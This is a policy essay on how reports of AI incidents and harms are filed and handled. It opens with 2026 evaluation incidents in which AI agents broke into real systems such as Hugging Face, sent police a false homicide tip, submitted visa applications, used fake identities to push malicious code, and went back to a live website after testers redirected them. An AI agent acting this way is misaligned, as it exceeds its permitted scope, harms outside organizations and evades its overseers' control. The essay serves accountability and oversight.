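In 2026, companies and researchers disclosed a series of near misses and minor incidents, mostly involving AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. The cases below arose in testing or developers' internal use rather than public deployment, with the partial exception of a set of probes of government websites that researchers have only partly traced. These cases can't show how often deployed models cause trouble, but they are good evidence about who notices problems.

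The best-known case became public on July 16, when Hugging Face announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had detected an intrusion by an autonomous AI agent system. The software developer Willison points out that Hugging Face didn't yet know whose model it was. OpenAI said on July 21 that the agents were its own. According to OpenAI, quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*, each company's security team noticed the activity on its own side before the two got in touch.

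Prompted by OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began reviewing its records of 141,006 cybersecurity test runs on July 23. By the next day it had found three incidents in which Claude models had got into real organizations' systems. The two organizations it managed to reach had noticed nothing, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The review missed a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff found it in August while assembling transcripts for METR, an independent evaluation organization.

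Even these dates may not be final. In a follow-up letter, the Office of Rep. Casar again asked Anthropic whether anyone there or at its testing partner had seen unusual network traffic before July 23. Anthropic's first reply had not addressed the question.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, detected its own incident within days. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system on July 28. Staff then discovered that an agent had been trying to get malicious code into a public software project, using fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer had spotted and refused the code, but presumably didn't know that it came from a government test.

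Outsiders had also seen part of what Anthropic disclosed in October. Philadelphia's police received the false homicide tip on July 18 and flagged it as spam, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The State Department received one of the 20 visa applications in May and the other 19 in August, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026). If someone had recognized the first application for what it was, the other 19 might never have been submitted.

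In *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (2026), Cable, Chiu and colleagues examined a web security service's public records and found agent activity dating back to at least March 6, including an attempt to hack an Australian government website. They linked some of the activity to OpenAI. A week later, in *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (2026), they reported more cases, though they found no sign that the agents had obtained anything that wasn't already public.

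The last case involved two small organizations, the evaluation firm Trajectory Labs and the research group Epoch AI. In October, agents in one of Trajectory's tests probed Epoch AI's website and impersonated its staff. The agents accessed no private data, according to Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*. Neely (2026) recounts in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* that Trajectory redirected the agents to a copy of the site, but they returned to the live one twice.

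| Event | Who noticed | Who told the public | Legal duty to disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of Hugging Face | Hugging Face and OpenAI, each on its own side | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Not in California, officials said; disputed in the EU |
| Four break-ins by Claude models | Anthropic, searching its records after OpenAI's announcement | Anthropic | None clearly applied |
| Malicious code sent to a software project | AISI's monitoring; separately, the project's maintainer | AISI | None clearly applied |
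| Visa applications | Anthropic | Anthropic | None clearly applied |
| False homicide tip | Police, as spam; Anthropic, two months later, as its model's work | Anthropic | None clearly applied |
| Probes of government websites | Outside researchers, in public records | The same researchers | None on the researchers |
| Probes of Epoch AI's website | Trajectory knew in time to redirect the agents | Trajectory and Epoch AI, on the same day | None, according to Neely |

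California officials said the Hugging Face breach fell below the state's mandatory reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI, which had originally opposed the law, then asked the state to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

Authorities could still act once they knew. California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. The AI Office in Brussels judged OpenAI's report on the breach insufficient and opened an investigation, Fischer and Presta write. Anthropic's voluntary October disclosures led the White House to demand immediate reports from developers, according to Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*.

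### What a narrower channel would have missed

Of the organizations on this list, probably only Hugging Face would have reported to a channel for victims. The others hadn't noticed, had lost nothing, or had mistaken the agent's work for ordinary spam.

A channel for users would have received none. The only people using these models were the testers.

Developers would have reported more, since OpenAI and Anthropic both found problems in their own systems. But developers don't always look for problems or disclose the ones they find. In May, OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board. OpenAI seems to have known for months before the public did, according to *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026). Fischer and Presta report that Google waited nearly two months to disclose that Gemini had hacked three companies during an outside lab's test, and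 did so only when The Wall Street Journal asked. In the AISI and Epoch cases, the people watching the agents worked for neither OpenAI nor Anthropic.

One disclosure can also lead to others. Hugging Face published on July 16, OpenAI published on July 21, and Anthropic began its review on July 23. OpenAI might well have come forward without Hugging Face's report, but Anthropic says OpenAI's announcement prompted its review. A rule that kept the first report private could have delayed the discovery of incidents at another company.

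The table leaves out every incident that nobody noticed or disclosed, so it can't show what share of problems each group catches. Problems are also easier to find in testing than in ordinary use, because an evaluator has full transcripts and knows what the agent was supposed to do. When someone makes a fake nude of a classmate, the developer's logs may record only that a user requested and received an image.

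### Complaints on someone else's behalf

Article 80 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people authorize a nonprofit to complain for them if the group has public-interest aims and is active in protecting people's data rights. In March 2025, for example, the Austrian privacy group noyb complained to Norway's regulator for a man whom ChatGPT had falsely described as the murderer of two of his children. The article also allows each EU country to let such groups complain without anyone's authorization.

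Authorizing a group to complain would help a woman in a fake sexual image, who may not want to describe it to an official and may not know which company's model produced it. It would not have helped Brooks in his second week, because he would have had to sign a complaint against a chatbot he thought was helping him make history. A group that needed no authorization could have acted for him. It could also report a harm spread thinly across people who don't know about it, or a hazard that has no victims. The Midas Project, for example, compared OpenAI's promises with what the company had published, and didn't need a client to do so.

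The EU AI Act already lets organizations complain in their own name. A GDPR-style rule would also let them act on a victim's behalf and receive whatever the victim could have claimed, such as an answer. The GDPR's conditions are worth copying too, because requiring a nonprofit active in the field would exclude a law firm recruiting clients for a lawsuit, though not a campaign group that sends only the worst examples it finds.

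Representative complaints give patchy coverage because groups have little money and choose cases that fit their campaigns. A harm that no group works on would go unreported. Such complaints can supplement an open channel but would be a poor replacement for one.

### Alerts from experts

The EU's scientific panel can alert the AI Office to a risk that hasn't hurt anyone. The Toronto worm is one such risk, and no victim or developer will report it.

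Alerts work less well for near misses, because the experts first have to hear about them. In the timeline by Cable and colleagues, OpenAI's agents were active on the German-language wiki from May 24 to June 22. The Commission appointed the panel during that period, and the new experts presumably did not know about the activity.

An expert panel therefore needs reports from non-experts. It would also help if a few members could begin examining a report on their own, with a majority vote required only for the formal alert.

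### Standing for evaluators and affected outsiders

A reporting channel for evaluators and outsiders is the remedy with the most direct support, because they had useful evidence in most of the 2026 cases. It would have to accept reports about an unknown model. Hugging Face couldn't name the model when it went public, and the police in Philadelphia didn't know that a model was involved. They could hardly have used one developer's form that asked for a product name.

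The report should instead go to a body that can ask several developers to search their logs. This works only if the logs still exist and the developers can recognize their own agents in them. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI, recommends rules on which data developers must keep and more reliable ways to trace an agent to its source.

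Outsiders also can't report what they haven't noticed, so the tester has to tell them. AISI contacted GitHub, which hosted the targeted project, and worked with it to notify the users whom the agent had approached. AISI (2026) acknowledges that none of these people were involved in the evaluation. Epoch AI has proposed making such openness standard. In Neely's summary, it wants evaluators to get informed consent before a test, monitor it actively and report fully afterward.

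If two parties can report the same event, each also takes a bigger risk by staying silent. Neely thinks Trajectory and Epoch were so candid because each could be sure that the other would publish. He concedes that two reports are little evidence and that both organizations had reputations to protect. Anthropic's fourth incident is some further evidence that outside involvement helps, since it came to light because the transcripts had to be prepared for METR, before METR had examined them.

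### Compulsory reports of near misses

GovAI recommends that governments extend mandatory reporting to near misses and to what models do during training, evaluation and internal use. The second change may matter as much as the first. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in Congress on July 23, would require reports of a short list of grave events, but only if they occurred "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. That wording would exempt most of the events in the table, however serious. The draft was dated July 13, three days before the Hugging Face breach became public, so its drafters may not have had such events in mind. Another federal bill would require companies to report dangerous behavior such as attempts to evade human oversight, Merken and Scarcella note.

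A near-miss rule needs a clear threshold. As Hoefer describes it, the new federal guidance counts an event as a near miss if it created "a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of an incident. Reasonable people could apply that very differently. After finding its fourth incident, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million for a closer look. These contained the same four incidents and no others as serious. That is one incident that serious for every 2.3 million flagged transcripts, so a rule that required a report for every unexpected connection would overwhelm the recipient.

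An action that nobody intended and that reached a person or system outside the test would be a better trigger for a report than a broken instruction. It would cover the false homicide tip, the visa forms and the code that the maintainer refused, without requiring anyone to have been hurt. A rule that required reports only when a model broke its instructions would have missed the tip, because Anthropic's instructions banned purchases, logins, new accounts, destructive submissions and the entry of personal data, but didn't forbid the model to send in a form.

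A duty to report also penalizes companies that look for problems, unless every company is required to look. The company that searches 481 million transcripts will have more to report than a rival that searches none. The duty to report should fall on whoever runs the test, whether or not they developed the model. If it applied only to developers, AISI and Trajectory would still have been publishing by choice.

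Companies also have reason to be wary of reporting. Hoefer points out that a candid report of what failed and what the engineers knew is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next failure. GovAI suggests trying safe harbors for firms that report early and honestly. It pairs this with independent investigations of the most serious cases, including serious near misses, so that a company couldn't get leniency by giving a vague account of its mistakes.

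### Confidential reports, as in aviation

American aviation once faced the same problem. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain while approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made much the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly survived. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed to pass the warning to other airlines.

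The Federal Aviation Administration set up a reporting program in 1975. It soon concluded that people would report more freely to an agency that couldn't punish them, and in 1976 it handed the job to NASA. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can all file. NASA removes the names and other identifying details, looks for hazards and warns those who can fix them. A pilot who files within ten days of unintentionally breaking a rule can usually avoid a penalty. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

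NASA has received about two million reports through the scheme and says it has never revealed a filer's identity. Flying has become much safer since 1976, but aircraft, cockpit warning systems and training have also improved, so it is hard to establish whether the reports have prevented crashes. NASA cautions that the number of reports doesn't measure how often a problem occurs. The protection from penalties probably also skews which problems get reported, because pilots who fear they have broken a rule have an extra reason to file.

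The most useful lesson for AI is to separate the people who collect reports of near misses from those who impose fines. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, one of the three federal agencies that will receive voluntary reports, cannot punish developers, so it could play a role like NASA's. Limiting protection to near misses also makes sense for AI. An engineer could describe a near miss in confidence, but filing a report would not protect a company whose model had hurt somebody.

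Removing names from reports would protect AI staff less than it protects pilots. Tens of thousands of flights take off in the United States every day, and "a crew descended too early" could refer to any of them. Only a few companies train the most capable models. If a report mentions agents that broke into a platform for sharing AI models, people in the industry will know whose agents they were, and colleagues may be able to guess who wrote the report. The agency collecting the reports could publish them in batches, after a delay and with the technical details generalized, but others would then be warned later.

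A confidential scheme for professionals would also leave out most of the harms from deployed chatbots that no victim is in a position to complain about. Pilots see nearly every near miss in their own cockpits, but engineers at an AI company don't see a family arguing over whether to trust a chatbot's medical advice, so relatives would need to be able to file reports as well.

### Where speculation should stop

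An injury requirement limits how many complaints are possible. Without one, the number is unlimited, because anyone can imagine a way for a chatbot to cause a disaster and can quickly generate a thousand more with a chatbot. Tamlyn Hunt's fears for Hawaii could have come from a resident of any state, about any AI company. Examining every fear of this kind would leave a channel little time for anything else.

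A channel can get much of the same protection by requiring evidence instead of an injury. The filer could provide a transcript, a log or a repeatable test of something a model did, or point to a specific step that the developer promised and didn't take. Hunt's fears would not meet this requirement. The Toronto worm would, because the researchers had demonstrated it, and so would the Midas Project's complaint, which a reviewer could check in an afternoon. The 2026 incidents would also qualify because they all left records, even though most of them injured no one.

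Requiring evidence screens out vague alarms better than it reduces the total number of alarms. Curl's maintainers now get plenty of working demonstrations of problems that no real user would run into. A filer with no injury to report should therefore also explain what would have to happen for someone to get hurt. AISI did this with its own case, explaining that it had allowed internet access and switched off some of the models' safety filters, and that the public can't use the models in that form. A reviewer can judge from this how far the test was from ordinary use.

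The evidence required of a filer should depend on what they could reasonably have. A researcher can run a test 300 times, but OpenAI's testers had only a few conversations that felt slightly off. A reasonable minimum would be one dated example and a sentence about who might be harmed. The testers could have met it by saving one flattering reply.

This minimum would still exclude someone with good theoretical grounds to fear a behavior that no model has yet shown. They can make their case in a research paper or to a legislature, where there is more time to debate future risks. The people running a channel for alarms about deployed models have to decide quickly which ones to investigate.

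## What the recipient owes the person who filed

The recipient of a report has to decide how to treat the person who filed it, as well as how to handle the alarm. Suppose the mother in Utah had found OpenAI's content form and described what ChatGPT was telling her son. OpenAI could have replied or stayed silent, and it could have told her what it found or simply used the information. Its choice would affect whether she could correct a reviewer's mistake and whether she would bother to file again, even though it wouldn't make the model any safer that day.

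### From receipt to decision

Acknowledging a report takes very little effort. CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), written with agencies in the United States, Japan, the Netherlands and Britain, suggests that software makers respond within two or three business days. A company with a billion users can't realistically promise everyone a reply from a person, but it can send a reference number automatically. Allan Brooks could then have checked ChatGPT's claim that it had filed a report by asking for the number. He would also have needed a page where he could look the number up, because ChatGPT might have invented it.

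Next, somebody has to sort the reports. The guide advises companies to keep flaw reports away from ordinary customer support, where staff may overlook or undervalue them. AI developers often do the opposite with reports about a chatbot's behavior. Google, for example, directs reports of content problems to the product's feedback button, where a warning about a psychotic episode arrives alongside complaints about slow replies. Asking whether anyone may be in danger now would help separate them. Some people would answer dishonestly, but a reviewer could usually tell after reading a few lines.

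A recipient that can't act on a report may send the filer elsewhere or forward the report. Many people will give up if they have to start again on another form. Reports also routinely need forwarding. AKOS, which regulates online platforms in Slovenia under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), handled 32 complaints in 2025. It judged 11 of them likely violations and referred those to its counterparts in Ireland and the Netherlands. The EU's AI Office asks for the filer's consent before it forwards a complaint, which makes sense for a report full of medical details. A form could ask for that consent at the start, so nobody has to request it later.

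The guide recommends that, during the examination, the recipient send the researcher regular updates and let them check the fix. This is most useful when the filer can still contribute. A researcher with a script could rerun her 300 conversations on the new version overnight. The mother couldn't test a fix, but she could answer questions about how her son used the product.

When a recipient explains why it rejected a report, the filer can decide what to do next. A filer who learns that the recipient couldn't reproduce the problem can send the full transcript, while one who learns that the model is meant to behave that way knows that more evidence won't help and can take the argument to a regulator. The curl project explains its rejections and eventually publishes every report, valid or not, so outsiders can judge whether the team was fair. A channel that receives families' medical stories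 couldn't publish them all, but it could publish how many reports it rejected and why.

### Petitions that require a decision

Companies and agencies can drop most of these courtesies when they get busy. On its page about the AI Act complaints tool, the European Commission promises only a reference number and, for complaints outside the AI Office's remit, a notice saying so. It doesn't promise a decision, a deadline or reasons, so a person whose complaint is within the remit may hear nothing after receiving the reference number.

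The US road-safety agency, NHTSA, has a stricter duty. Under the U.S. Code's *Petitions by interested persons for standards and enforcement* (2009), "any interested person" may petition for a defect proceeding, which is how an investor betting against Tesla could ask for a recall. The petition must state facts and briefly describe the order the petitioner wants. NHTSA must grant or deny it within 120 days, then either begin the proceeding promptly or publish its reasons for denial in the Federal Register.

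Petitioners have a right to a decision but not to an investigation. NHTSA's regulations let the agency consider its resources, priorities and chances of winning in court, so it can deny a petition about a problem that may be real.

Kevin Clouse's petition shows what a filer gets in practice. In a letter dated November 7, 2025, he asked NHTSA to investigate the 2022 Tesla Model 3, arguing that people couldn't easily find or reach the mechanical door release in an emergency. Investigators examined the owners' complaints he had sent and others in the agency's databases. NHTSA (2026) concluded that more investigation was unlikely to find a safety defect and that new rules would address the issue better. This explanation was useful to Clouse even though his petition was denied, because the same statute lets him petition for a new safety standard.

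However, the notice didn't appear until July 24, 2026, 259 days after the date on his letter. The agency has 120 days to decide and, according to NHTSA (2012), another 45 to publish the notice of a denial, so it should have taken no more than 165. An earlier Associated Press review of all 15 petitions that drivers had filed since 2010 found that NHTSA had missed the deadline on 12 (Claims Journal, 2014). The agency has fined carmakers millions of dollars for missing deadlines, but faces no penalty for missing this one. A later federal audit, *Weaknesses in NHTSA's Training and Guidance Limit Its Ability to Set* and enforce safety standards, found that the agency had failed to answer 87.5% of petitions to create or change those standards on time between March 2016 and December 2020.

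A granted petition can also lead to a long wait. Shepardson reported for Reuters that 26 of 27 defect investigations in an official sample from 2018 and 2019 missed the agency's internal targets.

An AI regulator could copy the duty to decide and to publish reasons, but 120 days would be far too long for a flaw in a single update, such as OpenAI's sycophantic update. The procedure would better suit problems that last through several versions, as chatbots' feeding of users' delusions seems to have done. It might also attract fewer frivolous petitions than expected, since drivers filed only 15 petitions in more than four years, though that was before chatbots made petitions quick to draft.

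### Appeals against a maker's refusal

A duty to give reasons still leaves the decision with whoever received the report. The CVE program, which numbers publicly known software flaws, authorizes many software makers, including curl, to number flaws in their own products. This saves work, but it also means that makers judge complaints about themselves. The program lets a reporter ask someone else for a decision.

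The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) deal with this by giving the maker only the first chance to decide. What happens after a refusal depends on whether the flaw is public:

- If it is public and the maker refuses or doesn't reply within 72 hours, a supervising organization called a Root must decide whether it is a vulnerability. If it is, the Root must have another organization assign a number within 72 hours of learning of the refusal.
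- If it is still secret and the maker says that no vulnerability exists, the reporter has to go through a dispute procedure.

Reporters have a quicker route once they have published. The rules also discourage makers from silencing reporters. A maker loses its right to decide first if it requires people to accept terms that interfere with assigning or publishing a number. A maker that can't reach a clear decision should assign a number anyway.

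An appeals process keeps curl from dismissing its least serious flaws, as Stenberg explained. The first formal dispute against the project reached the team on February 10, 2026. In *a CVE dispute*, Stenberg describes a bug in how curl checked the identity of sites whose names begin with a dot. Such names are illegal in the internet's naming system, so an attacker would probably have needed access to the victim's machine or network. The team had fixed the bug in December but decided it didn't deserve a CVE number. MITRE, the nonprofit that handled the dispute, asked curl for its reasons in February, May and June, and got much the same answer each time. "This seems like a great system," Stenberg wrote. MITRE sided with curl on June 24.

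The reporter got a written decision from an outside body, but it took 134 days. The CVE Program's dispute policy (2022) allowed three business days to acknowledge a dispute and five more to decide it, with extensions. A new version replaced that policy in July 2025, according to VulDB's *CNA Rules*.

It is hard to tell how often reporters win. runZero's *All American CVE Rejects* counted 120 disputed records among the 40,480 labeled 2025, but these are existing entries that somebody thinks are wrong, so the count leaves out reporters whose flaws never got an entry. Still, curl had rejected a great many reports before anyone appealed, so a right of appeal doesn't have to produce many appeals. It may mainly affect how carefully the maker decides in the first place.

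| Channel | What the filer can expect | Deadline | If the answer is no |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU complaints tool | A reference number, and a notice if the complaint is out of remit | None promised | No reasons or appeal promised |
| NHTSA petition | A decision | 120 days, often missed | Published reasons |
| curl | A reply from a person, then acceptance or rejection | None stated | Reasons, then a CVE dispute |
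| CVE program, flaw already public | A Root's decision if the maker refuses or is silent | 72 hours for the maker to respond | A further dispute |

The CVE rules forbid a refusal based only on the type of technology, so AI products are eligible. But the program covers only weaknesses that someone can exploit to damage the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system. It would cover an attack that makes a chatbot leak data, but not a chatbot that flatters a user into a delusion.

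An appeals body for model behavior would need its own standard, and it could start with the developer's published rules. The mother would then only have to show that ChatGPT's replies went against OpenAI's Model Spec, which discourages sycophancy. The reviewer wouldn't have to decide how chatbots should behave in general. A developer could respond by writing vaguer rules, so this would work better if a regulator also set a minimum standard.

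### Priority for accredited filers

The DSA also addresses the problem of long queues by letting national regulators name organizations as "trusted flaggers". Online platforms must give priority to these organizations' notices about illegal content and handle them without undue delay. Sekwenz, Beadle and Parkin (2026) explain in *There is literally zero funding* that an applicant must show expertise in a particular kind of illegal content, independence from the platforms, and a diligent, accurate and objective way of working. The status covers only the applicant's area of expertise.

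According to REspect! (2026), a German flagger, trusted flaggers also have a duty to publish a report at least once a year that breaks down their notices by platform, type of content and the action the platform took. Regulators can suspend or revoke the status of a flagger that sends imprecise, inaccurate or poorly supported notices. The platform still has to check each notice (European Commission, *Commission seeks feedback on draft trusted flaggers guidelines*, 2026), so the status speeds up the decision without guaranteeing that the platform will agree with the flagger.

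Before the DSA, platforms mostly chose their own favored reporters, and many still do. Radel-Cormann (2026), in *Publication of a study on trusted flaggers and Commission's draft guidelines*, reports that a study for the Commission found 47 voluntary schemes, 31 of them run by platforms. These schemes often chose members by reputation, so published criteria are fairer to organizations the platform doesn't know. Published criteria also admit some organizations with a stake. Agence Europe's *European Commission seeks contributions on draft guidelines on trusted flaggers under DSA* lists the Bank of Ireland among more than 70 trusted flaggers, and a bank presumably has a commercial interest in removing scams aimed at its customers.

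Accreditation takes a lot of work for a small group. Sekwenz and colleagues interviewed representatives of seven trusted flaggers, one of whom said the process had taken six or seven months and more than 200 hours of work. The flaggers' workload had grown but their resources had not. REspect! received trusted flagger status in October 2024 but couldn't send its first notices until January 2025, because it had to set up a reporting route with each platform separately. A small group of parents worried about chatbots would struggle to do all this.

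No figures measure directly how accurate the flaggers are. The nearest substitute is the share of reported content that platforms remove, and it varies enormously:

| Organization | Content removed after its reports |
|---|---|
| Point de Contact, France, 2025 | 97% of 29,640 notices overall, but 64% for intimate images shared without consent |
| digiQ, 2025 | Over 85% of illegal content reported through channels for experts |
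| e-Enfance, France | Less than half on Snapchat, YouTube and Facebook; little more than a quarter on X |

The Point de Contact figures come from Better Internet for Kids' *Point de Contact transparency report 2025* and INHOPE's *Point de Contact publishes 2025 transparency report*. The digiQ figures come from INACH's *digiQ's 2025 Annual Hate Speech Monitoring report*, and the last row comes from e-Enfance (2026). A low rate may mean that the flagger was wrong or that the platform ignored correct notices, while a high rate may mean that the platform deletes whatever a trusted flagger sends, including lawful posts. The results also depend on the subject, since child abuse images are usually easier to judge than insults. To measure accuracy, an independent reviewer would have to examine a random sample of the notices.

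There is better evidence that these organizations save platforms work. Point de Contact received 122,317 reports in 2025 and judged 45,086 pieces of content illegal. Several reports may have been about the same post, but the organization's staff evidently filtered out many reports before any platform saw them. A similar group for AI could take reports from families, ask for missing details and send the credible reports to developers. The mother wouldn't need accreditation, because the group would have it.

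People who file on their own may still get slow or inadequate responses. On Facebook, digiQ found that ordinary notices of illegal content waited a median of 41 days for an assessment. TikTok took half an hour but left nearly 80% of the content online, so a fast reply may not mean a careful review. HateAid's *Rights without reach* (2025) tested the rights the DSA gives users and found that platforms removed only about half of the illegal content HateAid reported. An AI developer that gives accredited groups priority should also set a maximum wait for everyone else, or it could satisfy those groups while the ordinary queue grows.

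The developer and the regulator would also have to agree on what the accredited groups may flag, because trusted flaggers report illegal content and a chatbot can reinforce a delusion without writing anything illegal.

### One report to several recipients

FLARE-AI, the reporting form that Longpre and colleagues built, addresses a different burden on filers: having to find every organization that needs to know. It opens with three questions, about harm, malicious use and child sexual abuse material, and the answers determine which questions come next. Only six fields are required, but filers can complete up to 30.

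The software then writes the report in a standard format that computers can read and suggests recipients based on the product and the problem. The filer can send it to several developers, security agencies and incident databases at once, or download it without sending it. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026), written by the form's developers, estimates that reporting one flaw to a dozen organizations by hand could take a day or more.

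Most of that saving hasn't happened yet. At its launch on July 1, 2026, FLARE-AI was a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organizations. No one has measured whether it leads more people to report. Longpre and colleagues leave that to future research, along with its effect on how quickly recipients sort reports. They did watch security researchers use early versions to report real flaws. The participants noticed, for example, that some questions lacked an "unknown" option. That option matters even more to a relative who doesn't know which model she is complaining about.

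Sending a report to everyone also multiplies the time wasted on a false alarm, which takes up six hours if 12 recipients each spend half an hour on it. If the report is good, each recipient may assume that another is dealing with it. FLARE-AI doesn't store reports centrally, which protects filers' privacy but leaves them to chase a dozen organizations for an answer. One of the recipients, perhaps a coordinator such as CERT, could agree to take the lead and tell the filer what the others have decided.

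### Publishing if nothing happens

A filer who gets no useful answer can go public. In coordinated disclosure, the researcher and the maker agree on a publication date, or the researcher sets one. If the maker has no fix by then, the researcher may extend the deadline or publish anyway, so the maker can't keep the problem secret by ignoring the report.

The deadline is a compromise, because attackers read the announcement too. The CISA guide allows for fixed periods, minimums, maximums and negotiated dates. It warns that a long delay doesn't necessarily reduce the risk, since attackers may find the flaw themselves, and that a secret shared among many participants is more likely to leak. The curl team warns Linux distributors about a serious flaw no more than seven days before it releases the fix, because the rules of the distributors' mailing list don't allow a longer period of secrecy. If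 the reporter thinks the next planned release is too far away, the team's policy is to consider an earlier one.

Recipients told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know whether a filer has published or soon will, because it affects which reports they read first. Of the 12 forms surveyed, only Google's and the CERT Coordination Center's include this question.

Publicizing a flaw seems to speed up fixes. In *An empirical analysis of software vendors' patch release behavior* (2010), Arora, Krishnan and colleagues found that, at any given moment, a company that hadn't yet released a fix was nearly two and a half times as likely to do so once the flaw was public. Those were conventional software flaws, which a programmer can usually correct once the company decides to make the effort.

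A company that tries to fix a harmful model behavior may not succeed in time, because retraining is slow and may not work. Going back to an earlier version helps only if that version was better, and Brooks's three weeks began after OpenAI had rolled back the April update. A company could therefore miss a 90-day deadline for a complete fix despite doing everything it reasonably could.

A fairer rule would require a quick response and allow more time for the fix. The developer might have a week to tell the filer whether it agreed there was a problem and what it would do until a fix was ready. It could warn users, interrupt very long conversations or limit a feature that made things worse. After that week, the filer could publish whether or not a fix existed, as long as the details wouldn't help an attacker. If the mother had read that chatbots sometimes tell people to distrust their parents,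 she might have recognized the pattern sooner.

Some people can use this fallback more easily than others. A researcher can publish a test without revealing much about herself and may gain a reputation from it. The mother would have to make her son's illness public, and few people might notice if she did. A channel could publish figures on its unresolved reports, such as how many describe the same behavior and how long the oldest has waited. Her report would then put some public pressure on the company without her having to go public.

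## Four entry rules compared on the same caseload

Answering, examining and reconsidering reports all take reviewers' time, so letting more people file reports leaves less time for each one. The example below illustrates this trade-off with invented figures for one month at an AI developer. The developer has about a dozen full-time reviewers, who together have 2,000 hours for the month.

| Who files | Reports | True alarms | Confirmed rate |
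|---|---|---|---|
| Harmed users | 600 | 30 | 5% |
| Researchers | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| Staff | 10 | 5 | 50% |
| Everyone else | 2,000 | 20 | 1% |
| Total | 2,710 | 85 | 3% |

A true alarm here is a report that a full review would confirm. Allan Brooks, once he had recovered, would count as a harmed user, and Steven Adler as a researcher. The mother in Utah and the study-help firm would fall under "everyone else". A full review takes four hours, so the team can complete 500 a month. If it has more reports than that, it reviews 500 chosen at random and never reviews the rest. The overall confirmed rate of 3% is in the same range as curl's confirmed rate in its worst year.

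### An ordinary month

If only victims may file, the channel gets 600 reports and the team reviews 500 of them. It finds 30 × 500/600 = 25 true alarms.

If only researchers and staff may file, the team spends 440 hours checking their 110 reports, at 4 hours each, and finds all 35 true alarms among them. The team leaves its other 1,560 hours unused and never receives the 50 true alarms that other people would have filed.

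If anyone may file and nobody sorts the reports, the team reviews 500 of the 2,710 reports and finds about 16 of the 85 true alarms (85 × 500/2,710). This is the worst result so far, even though more than twice as many true alarms reach the channel as under either restricted rule.

The fourth rule keeps the channel open and adds a quick sort. Someone spends ten minutes on each report and decides whether it deserves a full review. Suppose the sort keeps 80% of the true reports and rejects 90% of the false ones:

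- Sorting 2,710 reports takes about 452 hours. That leaves 1,548 hours, enough for 387 full reviews.
- The sort passes 0.8 × 85 = 68 true reports and 0.1 × 2,625 = 262.5 false ones, or 330.5 in all.
- The team has time to review all of these, so it finds 68 true alarms.

That is almost twice as many as the researchers-and-staff rule finds, although the sort throws away 17 true reports.

### Bad sorting and floods

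The open rule's lead depends on how many false reports the sort rejects. If it rejects only 70%, it passes 787.5 false reports along with the 68 true ones. The team can review 387 of these 855.5 reports, so it finds about 31 true ones (68 × 387/855.5), compared with 35 under the researchers-and-staff rule. The team would find the same number under both rules if the sort rejected about 74% of false reports.

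A flood of reports does more damage. If reports from everyone else rise to 6,000 with no increase in true ones, and the sort again rejects 90% of false reports, sorting all 6,710 reports takes 1,118 hours and leaves time for 220.4 full reviews. The sort passes 68 true reports and 662.5 false ones, so the team finds about 21 of the true ones (68 × 220.4/730.5). The open rule finds fewer true reports than the researchers-and-staff rule once everyone else sends more than about 4,300 reports.

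Part of this loss is avoidable. When reports flood in, the team spends more than half its hours sorting them, and then has no time to review most of those that pass. If it stopped sorting once it had as many promising reports as it could review, it would open only about half of the reports but find about 34 true alarms.

The remedy for too many tips also depends on who sends them. The US securities regulator, the SEC, received about 27,000 whistleblower tips in fiscal 2025, and about 12,000 of them came from two people, according to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). The law firm Arnold & Porter (2024) noted that the same two had sent over 14,000 of the 24,980 tips in 2024 and nearly 7,000 of the 18,354 in 2023. The number of tips from everyone else had been roughly flat since 2022. The SEC can permanently bar people who make three or more frivolous claims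 for a reward, but that rule doesn't cover the tips themselves.

If two people had sent the 4,000 extra reports in the example, the developer could group reports by filer, read a few from each and leave the rest until last. This would keep most of the extra reports from delaying the others, without turning anyone away. Grouping by filer wouldn't work if 4,000 people each sent one report after seeing the same television program.

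### Reviewing some people first

In this caseload, graded standing means that the team reviews reports from researchers and staff first, without sorting them. Those reports take 440 hours and yield 35 true alarms, as before. The team then has 1,560 hours for the other 2,600 reports, of which 50 are true:

- Sorting takes 433 hours and leaves time for 281.7 full reviews.
- The sort passes 40 true reports and 255 false ones, or 295 in all.
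- The team reviews nearly all of these and finds 40 × 281.7/295, or about 38 true alarms. With the first 35, that makes 73.

In the flood, sorting 6,600 reports takes 1,100 hours and leaves time for 115 full reviews. The sort passes 695 reports, of which 40 are true and 655 are false, so the team finds about 7 of the true ones (40 × 115/695), which brings the total to 42.

| True alarms found under each rule | Ordinary month | Sort rejects only 70% | Flood |
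|---|---|---|---|
| Victims only | 25 | 25 | 25 |
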